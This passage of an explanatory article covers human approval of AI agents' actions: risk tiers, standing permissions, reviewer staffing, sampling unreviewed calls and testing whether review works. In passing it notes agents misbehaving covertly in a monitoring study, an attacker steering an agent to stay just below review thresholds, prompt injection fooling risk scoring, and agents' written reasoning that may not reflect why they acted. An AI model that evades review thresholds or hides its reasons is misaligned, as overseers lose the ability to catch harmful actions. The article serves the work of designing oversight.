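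| Approved a routine refund without changes | A delay | The refund goes ahead, and the shop can cancel it for a day |

If nearly all her refusals concerned late returns, the shop could stop asking for her approval and involve people only when facts are missing or the refund is large.

### The survey of 86 deployed systems

Companies already seem to rely heavily on human review. TinyFish writes that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied on human verification. The figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey of people building agents and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025.

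Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the one about which methods gave them confidence that their system consistently produced high-quality output. About 23 chose a method involving people. The options included expert review and checking citations by hand, but also trying to break the system with misleading prompts, which a team may do only before release.

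Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers can't show that a team depends mainly on people, although the paper's abstract says teams do. The survey also didn't measure how many agents wait for approval or whether review changed any results. TinyFish adds that none of the systems compared outcomes with and without review, but the survey provides no evidence for or against this.

A closer measure of oversight is how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten, though the intervention could be anything from a careful check to a click.

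Six of the 20 teams interviewed let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a repair, which engineers carry out. Two teams have a model score its confidence in each answer, send the doubtful answers to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest. Most systems could wait for a reviewer, since 66% of 53 respondents said that a response could take minutes or longer.

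### Commands, plans, results and policies

A person can review an agent's work at four points:

| What the person reviews | What the person can best contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A command | Permission for one important action | People approve routine commands unread |
| A plan | Whether the agent has understood the goal | The danger may be in a detail the plan omits |
| A finished result | Whether it is good, when nobody has defined "good" | It may be too late to prevent harm |
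| A standing policy | Permission for many actions in advance | Its author may not foresee every situation |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the reviewer all the changes together. This makes it easier to see how the changes fit together, but it works only if none of them does lasting damage before the review.

Standing policies need the most care because one decision covers many actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. AWS advises against approving every future action of a given type, because then no person reviews any of them.

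IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives a narrower example. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorizes the agent with a digital credential that sets out which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer. A program then applies these limits to every payment, and secure hardware blocks anything outside them.

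The permission rules in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, are more questionable. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that project, even though a shell command can do far more damage than most edits. CodeBuddy reduces the risk by asking again if a similar command looks suspicious, for example because it also writes to an unexpected file.

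### Irreversibility and reach

Irreversible actions most need review beforehand, because nobody can correct them later. An action's *reach*, meaning how many people, records or systems it affects, determines how much harm a mistake does. An agent can't take back an email, whether it went to one colleague or 40,000 customers, but a mistake in the customer email will usually do far more harm.

AWS has published two slightly different schemes. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with an operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The other scheme requires one person's approval even for low-risk changes. An agent would then have to wait for approval to correct a typo on a help page, which seems wasteful if the company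 can restore the old page in seconds.

Both schemes work only as well as the program that assigns the risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules to assign it, because prompt injection could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. But a fixed rule based only on a folder's name would probably have rated deleting the test copy full of junctions as low-risk, so the rule should depend on what the command would reach.

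IMDA's triggers also include unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This could catch some dangers that nobody has listed.

Letting agents read data also deserves more caution than it usually gets. AWS and Tencent let agents read without approval, but 69% of the systems for which Pan and colleagues have data retrieve confidential information. An agent that has read a patient's record could leak it through a later web search, and nobody can undo that. Letting agents read such records without approval is reasonable only if something also checks what leaves the system.

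Limits on single actions aren't enough either. If the shop's agent may refund up to $100 at a time without asking, it could issue 500 refunds of $100 in a night and cost the shop $50,000. A limit on the daily total would stop it much sooner.

### What the reviewer sees

AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its possible consequences and the data behind it. IMDA prefers short requests that make the risk clear, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted. An agent that has misunderstood a task may also justify its mistake convincingly.

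It would be safer to start with facts that a separate program has established, such as how many files a command would delete and whether a backup exists. CodeBuddy instead explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it explains that a command backs up a database without changing the original. Most people will find such an explanation easier to understand than the command, but it isn't an independent check if the agent writes it.

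A request can also be designed to make the reviewer think. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. She would instead ask the reviewer which access restriction changed and which test shows that it still keeps people out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

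A 2021 experiment with 199 people, which Jarmak cites, provides some evidence for this approach. Measures that made participants think for themselves reduced their overreliance on AI, but explanations did not. Participants gave the most effective measures the worst ratings, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction will probably reject them.

### When nobody answers

AWS describes a mechanism that actually makes an agent wait:

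1. The workflow creates a token and pauses.
2. An approval application receives the token and shows the request to a reviewer.
3. The application returns the token with a yes or a no, and the workflow continues accordingly.
4. If time runs out, the request goes to another reviewer, or the workflow falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

IMDA also recommends refusing an agent's actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

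Refusing to act is safe only when waiting is safe. If an agent notices at 3 a.m. that someone is stealing customer data, refusing lets the theft continue. The company can prepare by letting the agent take a reversible step on its own, such as disconnecting the affected server.

Delays can cause trouble too. A manager who approves deleting a folder on Monday hasn't agreed to delete files colleagues add on Tuesday. Jarmak recommends that the system reject outdated approvals. She also recommends deciding in advance whether an unanswered request stops one action, the agent's whole task or every agent.

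### Who may widen an agent's permissions

An agent's good record can justify asking for approval less often, but someone with authority over whatever the agent could damage should make that decision. Jarmak recommends deciding separately for each type of action, since hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely change passwords. She cites a proposal to consider giving an agent more freedom once reviewers approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurements support that number.

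A clean record is also limited evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent has made 100 deletions without causing harm, its true rate of harmful deletions could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the usual 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless deletions in a row. Few agents will build such a record for rare and drastic actions, so Jarmak would always require human approval for irreversible actions with a wide reach.

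This is a good practical rule for now, but it doesn't show a difference in kind. It rests on a lack of evidence about the agent, and realistic tests on copies of real systems could supply some of that evidence. Even then, the agent would need approval if the action required the owner's permission.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approving the output. This makes sense for payments at a bank. It fits less well when a developer approves changes to her own project, because she benefits from the work and is also the person whose permission is needed.

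### What has been tested

| Design | What goes to a person | How it tries to keep review effective | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | High-risk or irreversible actions, and in one version low-risk changes | Relevant context, time limits, logs of every decision | Recommended, with no test reported |
| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, plus any the user chooses | Training, tracking of refusals and response times | Recommended, with examples from companies |
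| Mitchell and colleagues | Actions that need human judgement | Independent first views, breaks, rotation, planted errors | Some parts tested on other tasks |
| Jarmak | Cases that automated monitors flag, plus a sample of the rest | Tests of the monitors and of whether a refusal takes effect | One relevant experiment on flagging, plus experience with her own systems |

A 2025 study by Kale and colleagues tested flagging selected cases for human review. According to Jarmak, this detected about 15% more misbehaviour than spreading oversight over everything, at the same 1% false alarm rate. The agents were misbehaving covertly in a test environment, so the gain could be quite different in ordinary work.

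None of the four designs seems to have been tested as a whole on people supervising agents at work. The examples from Tencent and the recruitment company X0PA in IMDA's framework describe how the companies ask for approval, but not how many bad actions their reviewers catch.

Commercial pressure may also lead businesses to abandon good designs. In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), the analyst Jason Bloomberg argues that businesses will keep trying to make agents faster and reduce the number of people involved. One remedy he considers is moving people from approving actions to setting tasks, rules and limits at the start. But he also wants agents never to make decisions that directly affect the business. That would bring back many of the approvals he criticises, unless a rule written in advance counts as the human decision.

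### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, or 1,000 calls in total. If 10% of the calls go to people and each takes two minutes to review, that is 200 minutes of work every hour, enough for about 3.3 full-time reviewers. The number changes quickly with the share and the time:

| Share sent to people | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
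|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 8.3 | 33.3 | 166.7 |

Halving the share of requests sent to human reviewers saves as much work as halving the time they spend on each one. Reducing the share is usually better because it may remove only requests that never needed a person, while reviewers with half the time have to read less of every request.

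These figures are minimums because they assume that reviewers never pause and that requests arrive evenly. Four reviewers would be busy 83% of the time. If requests arrived at random and review times varied widely, requests would wait about two minutes on average for review, according to a standard queueing formula. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about 24 seconds. If the agents ran day and night, the company would need at least 14 people working 40 hours a week.

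Many of the requests for review will be false alarms. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and the trigger wrongly selects 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers will see about ten false alarms for every harmful call, even if the trigger catches every harmful call.

### The actions nobody reviews

If people see only 10% of the calls, no person sees the other 900 each hour. An attacker who controls an agent may learn what triggers review and stay just below the threshold. The rules may also miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and noticing those is one of the best reasons to involve a person.

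But people wouldn't see much more if they had to review everything, because the same 3.3 reviewers would have 12 seconds for each of the 1,000 calls. Programs can check every call, and people can examine a random sample of those that didn't trigger review.

The sample mainly tests the trigger. Suppose again that one call in 1,000 is harmful and that the trigger selects nine out of ten harmful calls. A harmful call then escapes review about every 10 hours. A reviewer who examines 9 of the 900 unselected calls each hour will find one of these missed calls only about every 1,000 hours. If the trigger were much worse and 1% of the unselected calls were harmful, the same sample would include one about every 11 hours.

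The company can improve its chances of catching harmful actions by sampling more heavily where the trigger is likely to fail, such as refunds just under the limit or calls to a new tool. Some harmful actions will still get through, so the objection is partly right. Limits on what an agent can do without approval are the main protection against them.

### Finding out whether review does anything

The simplest test of an approval system is to refuse an action and see whether it happens anyway. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make. An audit found that some scripts went ahead without approval when a required component was missing. She recommends switching off each part of the approval system in turn, in an isolated environment, and trying refusals, late answers and other routes to the same action.

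The company can then insert known bad requests to test whether reviewers notice problems. These requests must look ordinary and be unable to do any damage. The company also needs a fair number of them. A team that catches 8 out of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 49% to 94%, but if it catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. With one planted request per reviewer per day, four reviewers would reach 100 in five weeks. The company should also measure the reviewers' false alarm rate.

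Records of approvals are more useful when they include what reviewers changed. In an example from Jarmak, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting a detail such as which customer's data it covers. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make serious mistakes if it worked alone. The changes also show what the reviewer adds, and a program may be able to make the corrections that recur.

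IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, but a low override rate is ambiguous, and a quick reviewer may be an expert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the numbers. For example, a reviewer whose employer wants more refusals can easily refuse more.

Another test is to have an expert judge a sample of requests without seeing the agent's recommendation or the reviewer's verdict. TinyFish describes a study with more than 7,000 labels in which people who saw a model's suggestions moved towards them. Agreement rose from around 40% to as high as 87%, and people felt more confident in their answers. A second reviewer who sees the first verdict may also move towards it. If experts judging blind often disagree with one another, the company probably needs a clearer policy more than extra reviewers.

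The most direct test is to compare outcomes with and without review. For refunds below a certain amount, the shop could choose at random which ones go to the employee and later count the mistakes in each group. If 2% of refunds are wrong without review and 1% with it, the shop needs about 2,300 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review reduces mistakes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the shop needs about 47,000 in each group.

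Nobody should skip review of irreversible actions just to run an experiment. The company can test the actions that reviewers refused by running them on a copy of the system to see how many would have done harm. It can also have an automated check judge the same requests, without the power to block them, to see how many of the harmful actions the check would have stopped.
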